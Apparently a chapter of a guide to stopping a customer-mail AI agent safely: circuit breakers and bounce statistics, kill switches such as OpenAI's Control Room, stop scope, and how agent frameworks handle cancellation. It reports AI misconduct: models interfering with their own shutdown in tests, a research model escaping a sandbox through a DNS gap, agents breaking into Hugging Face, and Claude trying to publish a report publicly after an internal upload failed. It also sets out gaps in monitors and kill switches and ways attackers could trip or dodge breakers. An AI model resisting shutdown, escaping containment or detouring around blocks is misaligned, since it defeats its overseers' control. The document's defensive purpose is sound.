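An agent's circuit breaker protects the people who receive its messages, so it needs other signals besides errors. Bounces are useful, but if every address in the archive still worked, all 6,000 apologies would arrive without one.

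The breaker should count only permanent delivery failures, such as an address that doesn't exist, because a temporary failure like a full mailbox isn't evidence of a fault in the agent.

A complaint, such as a click on "report spam", is stronger evidence that a letter was unwanted. But complaints are slow and rare, because a recipient has to read the letter and then bother to report it. AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* suggests that for every recipient who complains, dozens more may have disliked the mail. AWS puts a sender under review at a complaint rate of 0.1%, which the customer-mail agent would reach with one complaint every 40 hours. Counting complaints over several days can reveal a lasting problem with the letters, but it is too slow to stop a burst.

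The gate's refusals are available immediately. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses them in its automatic mode, in which a classifier checks tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocked calls in a row or twenty in a session.

In the archive fault, refusals would trip the breaker sooner than bounces. The gate allows five letters a day to people who haven't written for 30 days and refuses the rest. If the threshold is ten refusals in the last 50 attempts, the breaker trips at about the 15th attempt, three seconds after the fault begins, when only five apologies have been sent. The ceiling alone would have limited that day's apologies to five, but the breaker also alerts staff and stops any other letters that the same fault produces.

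A breaker that falls back on human approval when it trips, as Claude Code's does, can hand the decision to a weaker check. Anthropic reports that in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Someone who gets an alert a few times a year will probably look harder than a programmer clicking through dozens of prompts, but it is still safer for the mail agent's breaker to block everything than to ask an employee to approve letters one by one.

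Repeated identical calls suggest that an agent is stuck. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a detector that keeps the last 30 tool calls, warns after 10 repetitions and blocks after 20 if the results are also identical. A general breaker for calls that make no progress trips at 30. Before comparing the results of two sends, the detector removes details such as the message number and the time. All of this is off by default, but a narrower guard is on and ends a run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times just after compaction.

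The apologies to the archive would get past this detector because each has a different recipient, so each counts as a different call. OpenClaw also counts within a single run where it can, so it might miss repeats if the faulty update starts a new run for every case. The sending service can do better by removing the name and case number from each letter and comparing the remaining text across all the workers. Twenty nearly identical letters in an hour would be unusual for an agent that answers individual questions.

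Recipients can also be unusual in ways that no rule forbids. This agent normally writes to customers who have written within the past day or so. During the archive fault, the first few letters go to customers who last wrote months ago, so the change shows before any bounce has come back. A product recall would look the same, but the company would then have good reason to write to old customers. Staff therefore need a way to announce such a mailing beforehand.

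Separate thresholds for each signal are easier to check than one combined score, and the log can record which one tripped the breaker. The short sample code in *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) shows how a combined score can fail. It adds up weighted signals, pauses an agent at a score of 0.60 and halts it at 0.80. Any sign of secret data halts the agent separately, but the other weights add up to only 0.75, so they can never trigger a halt. Writing actions contribute at most 0.05, however many there are. The code does have fixed limits on time, tool calls and tokens that would end a run.

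### The threshold as a statistical test

Suppose the breaker trips when at least 5 of 50 letters bounce. A healthy bounce rate for this agent might be 1%, because people who have just written rarely have dead addresses. The breaker should almost never trip at that rate and almost always trip at the archive fault's 20% rate.

If letters bounce independently, each with probability p, the probability that exactly k of n letters bounce is:

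P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from n. The sum of P(0) through P(4) is the probability that 50 letters stay below the threshold, and one minus that sum is the probability that the breaker trips. The table compares this rule with one that uses a longer window.

| | 5 bounces in 50 letters | 10 bounces in 200 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a trip at 1% bounces | 0.00015 | 0.00004 |
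| Probability of a trip at 10% bounces | 0.57 | 0.996 |
| Probability of a trip at 20% bounces | 0.98 | Over 0.9999 |
| False trips a year, checking separate blocks | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| False trips a year, checking after every letter | About 3 | About 0.4 |
| Letters sent before a trip in the archive fault | About 27 | About 52 |

At 600 letters a day, the agent fills 12 blocks of 50 each day, or 4,380 blocks a year. With a 0.00015 chance of a false trip per block, that gives roughly two false trips every three years.

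A breaker that checks after every letter reacts sooner but has more opportunities to trip by chance. It trips whenever a letter bounces and at least four of the previous 49 have also bounced. At the normal bounce rate of 1%, the probability of four or more bounces in 49 letters is about 0.0015. The agent's 219,000 letters a year produce about 2,190 bounces, so the breaker would trip by chance about three times a year.

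The longer window is more accurate but slower. As in the earlier example, the short window stops the archive fault after three and a half minutes. With the long window, the tenth bounce comes from about the 50th letter, which goes out after 15 minutes, and the bounce report arrives a minute later. By then 52 letters have gone out, more than the 50 the company decided it could tolerate. The short window is the better choice here, as long as someone is available to handle three false trips a year.

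The short window is less reliable at catching a moderate fault. At 10% bounces, a block of 50 letters trips the breaker only 57% of the time. Three blocks raise the probability to 92%, but by then 150 letters have gone out. A fault that produces 4% or 5% bounces may continue for a long time, with the daily ceiling as the backstop.

Real bounces are also less independent than the formula assumes. If a large employer closes its mail server, all its staff's addresses fail at once, and an agent that is working correctly could trip the breaker in one morning. The company should run the rule over several months of past mail and count the trips before relying on the calculated figures.

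The sending service has to match each bounce to the letter that caused it. If the ceiling failed and the workers sent 300 letters a minute, 300 newer letters would leave before the first bounce came back. A window of the latest 50 letters would then show no bounces. The service can avoid this by marking each letter when its report arrives and tripping the breaker if any 50 consecutive letters include five bounces.

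### How Amazon pauses senders

Amazon's mail service, SES, has a circuit breaker for its customers that, like an agent's, protects others from the sender. AWS explains that SES customers share internet addresses. If a mail provider blocks one of those addresses because of a bad sender, it also blocks everyone else who uses it.

AWS advises senders to keep permanent bounces below 2%, puts an account under review at 5%, and may pause it at 10%. For complaints, it starts a review at 0.1% and may pause the account at 0.5%. A sender under review can keep sending while it fixes the problem, but AWS may pause an account without a review if the problem is very serious or keeps returning. Before pausing certain accounts, AWS examines them under a status called "pending sending pause", according to its *Reputation metrics messages*.

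A company can't rely on this as its own breaker. AWS calculates the rates over a "representative volume" of each customer's mail, which varies with the customer's sending habits and can include mail sent long ago. If that volume were 10,000 emails, the customer-mail agent would have to send about 2,100 apologies before its bounce rate rose from 1% to 5%. The sender's statistics also leave out some complaints that can lead to a pause, such as those that recipients send directly to Amazon. AWS sends its warning to the account's registered email address, which staff may not read.

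Customers can also set up their own automatic pause. AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending for your entire Amazon SES account* describes an alarm that monitors the account's bounce or complaint rate and starts a small program to turn sending off. AWS recommends thresholds below its own review levels. The pause covers only one AWS region, so a backup service in another region would keep sending. This is a useful second breaker, but because it depends on the account's overall rates, the count of 5 in 50 at the company's own gate will usually react much sooner to a sudden fault.

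### What a trip should block

An agent that finds one tool blocked may look for another. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might use a different scanner or upload the file without an equivalent check. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload of the report to an internal drive failed. A classifier blocked the attempt to publish it.

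The breaker should cover a type of effect, such as contacting customers, across every tool that can produce it. If it blocked only the e-mail tool, the agent might send the same messages as texts or post them as comments on support tickets. The harness should also end or suspend the affected runs, so that the model doesn't spend hours trying to get around the block.

The breaker can stop some of the company's agents and leave others running. If the fault is in mail sent to customers, an agent that sorts incoming letters can carry on. But if the operator doesn't know how far the fault extends, it is safer to stop more at first and restore each type of action separately.

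### Closing the breaker again

The agent must not be able to reset its own breaker. The company should give that power to a few named employees whose passwords and keys the agent can't read. At least one of them should be available whenever the agent runs.

These employees also need a standard of evidence. Before it restores a paused account, AWS asks the sender to explain what caused the problem, what the sender has changed and how those changes prevent a recurrence. AWS doesn't accept changes that are only planned. For the archive fault, the employee would have to identify the database update, restore the status of the closed cases and show that the same update can't run again unchecked. An absence of new bounces wouldn't be evidence of a fix, because no letters go out while the breaker is open.

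The half-open state then tests the repair with a few letters. Suppose the sending service releases 20 letters at one a minute, so that each bounce can arrive before the next letter leaves, and the trial ends at the first bounce. If the fault is still present and 20% of letters bounce, the chance that all 20 arrive is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. On average the first bounce comes at the fifth letter, so a failed trial sends about five unwanted letters. A healthy agent with 1% bounces fails the trial 18% of the time, and staff then have to examine the bounce and start again. This adds little work because the breaker trips only a few times a year.

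The trial letters have to include the kind that tripped the breaker. Twenty replies to people who wrote that morning would all arrive even if the archive were still wrong. An employee should also read each trial letter before it leaves, to catch any that are polite and correctly addressed but unwanted. When the trial ends, the service should clear the old bounces from its window, or the next ordinary bounce could trip the breaker again.

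Actions queued while a breaker is open can cause a second incident when the breaker is released. OpenAI (2026) reports an outage of this kind on 4 March 2026. While a breaker paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to the company's models, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, the queued changes all ran at once and took several programs that run the models out of service together. Requests to several models slowed down or failed for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the capacity by hand.

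OpenAI said it would add safeguards against large batches after long pauses and make the status of its breakers easier to see. The mail agent's queue holds at most 40 letters, which limits any such batch. The company should still discard letters the agent wrote from faulty data and have it write new ones after the repair. For each remaining letter, the sending service should check that the case still needs an answer. The service should also start with an empty token bucket so that 20 letters don't go out together. Cancelled and duplicated letters need further safeguards.

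### When a breaker does harm

An outsider can trip a breaker on purpose. An attacker could send the company five letters with return addresses that don't exist. The agent would answer all five, the answers would bounce, and the breaker would stop mail to every customer. The attack takes almost no effort, and the letters contain no hostile instructions for a filter to find.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing groups of agents, has the same problem. Three freezes of agents within 20 minutes stop the whole mission, so an attacker can force a stop by causing harmless-looking anomalies at the right intervals. *AgentCity* proposes having people review freezes and remove false alarms from the count, and setting a higher threshold for agents with a good record. The higher threshold makes the attack harder, but a trusted agent could do more damage if someone took control of it.

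For customer mail, a separate breaker for first-time correspondents would contain the attack. Bounces from their addresses would trip only that breaker, which would stop replies to other first-time correspondents but not to existing customers.

An attacker may instead want the agent to keep running, and so try to stay below the threshold. In one attack tested in *Persistent Billable State*, the attacker starts with small amounts of text, takes each further call from the agent as evidence that the text is still under the limit, and then increases the amount while keeping a safety margin. An attacker who could hold the mail agent's bounces to four in every 50 letters would never trip the breaker, and only the ceilings and the other signals would limit the damage.

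False trips also stop useful work. If the breaker trips at six on a Friday evening and nobody can reset it until eight on Monday, the agent is off for 62 hours. At its usual rate, about 1,550 letters would go unanswered. A milder first response interrupts less work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers for markets in which agents trade with each other, with responses ranging from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The mail agent could drop to one letter every five minutes after three bounces in 50 and stop completely after five.

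A two-step circuit breaker can work very badly, as it did in China's stock market. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) describes the rules that took effect on 1 January 2016. All trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main share index moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% by 1:12 in the afternoon. Trading resumed after the break, and within seven minutes the index was down 7%. On 7 January it hit the 5% level at 9:42 in the morning and the 7% level at 9:58, so the market was open for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January, after four trading days.

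According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts and investors thought the two levels of China's market circuit breaker were too low and too close together. The regulator said the breaker wasn't the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for research on emerging economies, reports that the regulator also found the breaker had amplified the market's swings.

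One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders who fear being locked in by a halt rush to sell before it and so help to cause it. Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a trigger, and that this didn't happen in a comparison period without the breaker. Ordinary volatility stayed about the same. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts a sharp rise in volatility near the trigger and reports data that support its model. Earlier studies of the magnet effect also disagree, and the Chinese breaker existed for only four days, so it remains uncertain how much the breaker was to blame.

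An agent with a task to finish might rush to send messages if it could see that one more bounce would stop its mail. It is an open question whether language models behave this way, but the harness can avoid the risk by leaving the bounce count out of the model's input.

The gap between the two levels matters for the mail agent too. When trading resumed in China, the index had already fallen 5%, so a further two points were enough to end the day's trading. If the mail agent slowed down at four bounces and stopped at five, a single chance bounce after the slowdown would stop it. If it slowed down at three, it would take two more bounces to stop it. At one letter every five minutes, with a fifth of them bouncing, that would give staff about 50 minutes to respond.

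## Building a kill switch

The ceilings, the deny-list and the circuit breaker would not stop the customer-mail agent from falsely promising refunds, even to dozens of customers a day. The fault would continue until an employee happened to read one of the letters. That employee needs a kill switch that cuts off everything that could send another letter, and the authority to use it.

### What to cut

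An agent depends on several things at once, and a stop that cuts only one of them can leave the others running.

| What the stop cuts | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | New decisions and new letters | Programs the model has already started, and letters waiting in the queue |
| The key to the mail account | Sending through that account | The workers, which go on writing letters and using their other tools |
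| The workers' network access | Their contact with the model, the case records and the queue | The sending service on its own machine, and changes to local files |
| The workers' processes | The agent's own code | Sub-agents on other machines, and any platform that restarts the workers |
| The scheduler | Future runs | Runs already under way |
| Sub-agents | The work they were doing | The parent agent, which may start new ones |

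For the mail agent, the kill switch should first block all letters at the sending service, because every letter passes through it last. The remaining steps are then less urgent. The scheduler should be stopped next, since it could otherwise start new workers as fast as staff shut down the old ones. Staff can then cut off the model and suspend the workers rather than delete them, because their memory and files may show what went wrong.

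Cancelling the mail account's key is a good backup in case the sending service ignores the stop order, but it may not work at once. Many mail servers check the key only when a connection opens, so the kill switch also has to close connections that are already open. Keys that expire quickly limit the damage if every other measure fails. If the sending service has to fetch a new key every ten minutes and the company stops issuing them, the service can send for at most ten more minutes. At the present ceiling, that is at most 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 emails.

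In August 2026, ahead of formal guidance, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that this includes cutting the agent's network access and its communication with the model. Those two cuts would not be enough for the mail agent, because the sending service could still release up to 40 queued letters.

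Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so each of these cuts should work without the agent's cooperation.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has built a kill switch that cuts model output across its research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can stop any of them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explain the steps:

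1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run or a test of a model. The job's code asks Control Room for an identifier. If the job uses agents, it must also have an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the work is safe to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if the answer is yes.
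4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program sends Control Room a stop order with the same identifier. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
5. When the job next asks for output, Control Room refuses permission and the engine rejects the request.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because it would be less reliable in research code. Raj reports that jobs from many teams run on the company's systems and their code changes often, while requests to the engines follow a few uniform paths. If each job had to stop itself, one researcher's mistake could disable the switch for that job. With the check in the engine, a job gets no more output after a stop order, even if it keeps running.

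A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work. OpenAI attributes the delay to caching. The engines handle so many requests that checking each one with Control Room would be a heavy load, so they store a recent "yes" and can reuse it for a short time after the job has lost its permission. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

The effect of a 35-second delay depends on how fast the system acts. In that time, four mail workers could send 175 letters with no ceiling, but only one or two with a ceiling of two a minute and no permits saved up. A mail agent that sends 600 letters a day doesn't need the cache, because the sending service can check for a stop order before every letter.

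Control Room also fails closed, so if it breaks down, the engines refuse all requests from research jobs.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's own code can keep running after Control Room cuts off its access to the model. If the model has already written and started a program that posts a message every minute, that program can keep posting. A job that can reach an outside chatbot can still get model output that Control Room doesn't govern. The switch also can't take back anything the job has already sent.

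Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. The company has other ways to take down the models it serves to customers, so a business that rents one still needs its own switch. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for Control Room, or said how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms. The 35-second figure therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

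### The stop order that came too late

An incident two months earlier shows why a fast switch isn't enough. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was working in a sandbox meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that it sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France".

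OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged it on Slack three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

The stop time was therefore up to about 168 minutes, of which detection and acknowledgement took no more than 18. If Control Room had existed and the reviewer had used it straight away, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes. But the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an order, so the new switch would have made no difference if the staff had been just as unsure whether to give one.

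In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. If the September alert belonged to this category, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the breach, but it continued for about two hours longer than that.

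The rule left the last step to people, who had reason to believe that software would do it for them. When the automatic stop failed without any signal, people could easily have assumed that the run had been judged harmless. An alert should therefore state whether the agent has stopped. For the mail agent, the most useful evidence is the time it last sent a letter, since the screen could still show "stop requested" while letters keep going out.

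### Who may order a stop

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier NCSC guidance advised organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security, says someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

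The employee who noticed the mail agent's unwanted apologies needed ten minutes to find someone with the authority to stop the agent. Giving the employee that authority would require no new software, and it would cut the stop time from 31 minutes to 21 and the maximum number of unwanted letters from 82 to 20 + 2 × 21 = 62.

Many people should be able to stop the agent, but only the few who may reset the circuit breaker should restart it. A mistaken stop of 20 minutes in the busiest hour delays about 40 replies, which the staff can send later, while a mistaken restart sends letters that nobody can recall. The company should tell employees in advance that it won't blame them for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, or they will look for a manager before stopping the agent.

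Anyone on duty should be able to stop the mail agent from a phone as well as from the office. Summer Yue had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop her OpenClaw agent from her phone. The switch should be on a page that works without the agent, because the agent would treat a stop request sent to its own mailbox as another email to answer.

People outside the company may be the first to notice a fault. In its August advice, the NCSC asks operators to make it easy for others to identify where an agent's activity comes from. This will shorten the stop time only if each letter includes a contact address or telephone number that reaches an employee who can use the switch. If complaints go to the agent, it may reply with letters of apology, which would add to the unwanted mail.

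### Stops ordered by monitors

A monitoring program can trigger a stop without waiting for anyone to read an alert. Control Room accepts orders from monitors as well as people. In the refund example, a second language model could compare each letter with the company's refund policy. This relies on a model's judgement again, but a monitor that can only stop the agent can't send anything by mistake.

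False alarms are the main difficulty. If the monitor wrongly flags one letter in a thousand and each flag stops the agent, 600 letters a day will produce about 219 unnecessary stops a year. Staff would soon restart the agent without checking why it stopped. The monitor could instead hold each flagged letter for an employee to review, and stop the agent only after three flags within an hour. If the errors are independent, this would cause less than one false stop a year.

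This rule would still catch the false refund promises reasonably soon. Suppose one letter in ten is about a refund, or 12 in the busiest hour, and the monitor recognises half of the false promises. The third flag would come at about the sixth promise, half an hour after the fault began. The gate would have held three of those six letters, so only three would have reached customers. On a quiet evening, however, three flags might never fall within an hour, so employees also have to read the held letters promptly.

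Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity they check, though the share varies widely. A monitor that checks one short letter at a time should cost less than one that tracks an agent through days of research.

### When nobody answers

An alert may arrive while the person on duty is asleep or has no phone signal. The company can prepare for this with a version of the dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of the handle. After an alert, the sending service starts a timer, and if nobody makes a decision before it runs out, the service stops all letters.

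The tolerable number of unwanted letters determines the length of the timer. For the mail agent, a limit of 50 letters allows a stop time of 15 minutes. If the alert goes out five minutes after the fault begins, the timer can run for ten minutes. OpenAI's 30-minute timer would be too long, because the agent could send 20 + 2 × 35 = 90 letters in 35 minutes.

Acknowledging the alert must not cancel the timer. In September, OpenAI's reviewer acknowledged the alert in three minutes, but the run continued for hours. The timer should end early only if an authorised employee stops the agent or records why the alert is false. Someone who needs more time to investigate can stop the agent first.

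Regular check-ins are less useful. The company could require the person on duty to confirm every two hours that the agent may continue, but a fault that began just after one confirmation could still release 20 + 2 × 120 = 260 letters before the next. Confirmations every 15 minutes would meet the limit of 50, but people who have to confirm that often will do it without checking. If nobody is on duty at night, it is simpler to have the agent hold its letters as drafts until morning.

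Frequent check-ins work well for programs. A crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong, because neither sends alerts. The monitor can therefore send a short signal to the mailing service every 30 seconds, and the service can stop all letters if it receives no signal for two minutes. The drawback is that a fault in the monitor also stops the letters.

### Choosing the scope

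If the only switch turns off everything, employees will hesitate to use it. The table assumes that a stop lasts for the busiest hour and that one letter in ten is about a refund.

| Scope of the stop | Replies delayed | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 1 or 2 | The agent keeps writing to the same customer |
| All refund cases | 12 | The fault concerns one subject |
| All the agent's letters | 120 | The cause or extent is unknown |
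| All automatic messages from the company | 120, plus order confirmations and password resets | Several agents are affected, or someone has stolen a key |

For false promises of refunds, the stop in the second row would be enough, and employees could answer 12 customers an hour themselves. But that stop relies on correct labels. If the agent labels the cases, it could mislabel a refund case and the letter would still go out. The label should come from the customer's form or from an employee. If neither is available, stopping all the agent's letters is safer.

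The sending service can support several scopes by keeping a list of stop orders, each naming a case, a subject, an agent or a type of action. Before releasing a letter, the service checks the list and refuses the letter if any order covers it. Lifting a narrow order leaves a broader one in force, just as a permission in a deny-list system can't cancel a prohibition. Two employees who respond to the same fault also can't undo each other's stops by accident.

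An order to stop an agent needs to stop its sub-agents too. A switch like Control Room stops whatever uses a given identifier, so if the mail agent could obtain a fresh identifier for each sub-agent, an employee would have to find and stop them one at a time. The service that issues identifiers should record which agent asked for each one, apply any stop on an agent to all its descendants, and refuse to issue new identifiers to any of them while the stop lasts.

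OpenAI used a broad stop followed by a gradual return after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It paused its most advanced models in all research jobs that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI says it fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each job separately before allowing it to resume. It says that meeting its new security standards involved great cost and delay. A narrower stop would have disrupted less research, but the company would have needed to know which jobs were safe.

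### The case against relying on a switch

For faults that the company has foreseen, a kill switch belongs at the very end of the list of safeguards, because it acts too late and interrupts too much useful work. The circuit breaker stops the apologies to the archive after about 27 letters, while up to 62 could go out before an employee with a switch stopped them. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, made a related point after the summer's incidents, saying that detection alone after the fact "will not be enough". NDTV likewise notes that Control Room doesn't prevent a model from attempting something risky.

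If the company hasn't thought to build a monitor for false refund promises, it still needs a switch to stop them. Suppose an employee reads one of the letters two days after the fault began. At 60 refund letters a day, about 120 customers already have a promise the company may have to honour or withdraw. Without a switch, that number would grow by 60 every day until a programmer found and repaired the fault. Even a slow stop is very useful when the fault would otherwise continue for weeks.

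How disruptive a kill switch is depends on its design. Stopping the refund cases for an hour delays 12 replies, which is acceptable even for a false alarm. Turning off every automatic message is disruptive, and the company should expect to do it rarely. A more serious risk is that a company with a kill switch feels safe enough to raise its rate ceilings. Doubling the ceiling from two letters a minute to four would raise the number of unwanted letters in a 21-minute stop from 62 to 104, even if the switch worked perfectly.

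### Products and laws

Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, a computer-security company, sell or have built kill switches for agents, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. A buyer has to ask what each product shuts off. One that revokes an agent's login may leave its scheduled jobs running under another account, and one that blocks access to the model won't remove emails already in the queue. The buyer should also ask for the longest delay between an order and its effect, whether the product covers sub-agents, and what happens to the agent if the product fails.

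Members of the U.S. Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Because the duty would fall on the companies that make the models, a business that runs a mail agent would still have to build its own switch to stop outgoing mail. It would also have to plan for its supplier suspending the model.

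Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a stop requirement for individual systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. When the requirement applies, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An agent that only answers customers' questions would usually not be high-risk, but one that decides who gets a loan could be.

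Requiring a safe state is useful for any agent, because stopping at an arbitrary moment can leave work half done. If an agent stops after paying a refund but before recording the payment, the next run may pay the customer again.

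## Handling actions already under way when the system is stopped

When someone stops an agent, some of its messages may still be in the queue, some may be on their way to the mail provider, and some may already have been sent. An in-flight action is one that the agent has begun or queued but that hasn't passed its commit point when someone orders the stop. If the company restarts the agent without knowing what happened to each message, it may send some twice and never send others.

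### After the screen shows "Stopped"

Suppose an employee presses the stop button, which ends the four workers but leaves the sending service running. The service has already used up its permits, so it is sending one letter every 30 seconds.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 to 10:01:00 | The sending service hands three letters to the mail provider, which confirms each one |
| 10:01:30 | The service starts to send a fourth letter |
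| 10:01:31 | The employee presses the button, the workers end, and the screen shows "Stopped", with 12 more letters in the queue |
| 10:01:32 | The provider accepts the fourth letter, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives |
| 10:02:00 | The service has had no answer, so it sends the fourth letter again |
| 10:02:30 | The service sends the first of the 12 queued letters, then another every 30 seconds |
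| 10:08:00 | The last queued letter leaves |

The provider accepts 14 letters in the six and a half minutes after the screen shows "Stopped", and one customer gets the same letter twice. A kill switch that blocks the sending service itself would hold back 13 of the 14, but not the fourth letter, which was already on its way. The company doesn't know whether that letter arrived.

### How six frameworks handle a stop

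Many companies build agents with a framework, a code library that supplies most of the harness, including ways to pause, cancel and time out a run. Khan, an independent researcher, tested six of them against four properties that an operator would expect:

- While a run waits for a person's decision, none of the actions it should hold back takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
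- When a run resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The frameworks don't formally promise any of this. Khan infers the properties from the features' names and documentation, so he describes the failures as a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves open whether they are bugs. Each of his test programs runs a small fixed workflow, without a language model, and logs when an action takes effect. In the table, "yes" means the failure occurred.

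| Framework | A parallel action runs during an approval pause | An action repeats on resume | A cancelled action lands | A timed-out action lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
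| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failure during an approval pause is the most serious, because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. If the mail agent asks to pay a refund, which needs approval, and in the same step asks to send a letter confirming it, the framework pauses the refund but sends the letter. An employee who rejects the refund is then too late to stop the letter. Deciding faster doesn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework can receive a decision.

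Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph to check whether his hand-written tests were special cases. He found that the pause stops later steps but lets the current one finish. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval in the workflow.

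When either version of LangGraph resumes after a pause, it reruns the interrupted part of the workflow from the beginning, so any actions that part took before the pause happen again. LangGraph's documentation warns about this. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid it by saving completed work.

Cancellation failed in at least one case in all six frameworks. In the Python frameworks, a tool running in a separate thread carried on after the framework had reported the cancellation. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's cancelled cleanly when the programmer had written the tool in a form that Python can interrupt, so the same action can be safe or unsafe depending on a detail that an operator never sees. Timeouts varied more. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which is sensible because the timeout wouldn't stop the tool. CrewAI reports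 the timeout only after the late action has finished. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan imposed one from outside.

Khan tested whether real models trigger the approval failure by giving four of them three tasks chosen to invite parallel calls and running the results through LangGraph. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model never produced the risky combination of calls. The action ran every time a model produced that combination. Current models may behave differently from these older ones.

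The combination was much rarer in tasks that Khan hadn't written. On τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service work, GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time, though GPT-4o put several changes into one step in 9 of the 52 steps in which it changed anything. Khan therefore calls the gap latent, since the frameworks allow the failure but the models' behavior usually prevents it. That behavior depends on the task. When Khan chose five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as publishing something and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

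The study is a preprint by a single author, Khan, who also built the repair he recommends. His test results were the same in at least three computing environments, and he found 13 public reports of related failures from other users. None of those reports describes an action that ran while someone was deciding whether to approve it, so the only evidence for that failure comes from his own experiments.

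*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) applies a 30-item checklist to Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. Crewroom passed a test of the basic rule that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but it failed the checklist's full item on stopping. Overall, it met 11 of the 30 items and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other five.

### A gate that remembers decisions

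Khan's repair is his outside gate, SoundGate. The harness submits each action with the number of its run and a key, a label that stays the same whenever the harness retries that action. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with the same run number and key, it refuses this one as a duplicate.
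3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it records the action as released and lets it through.

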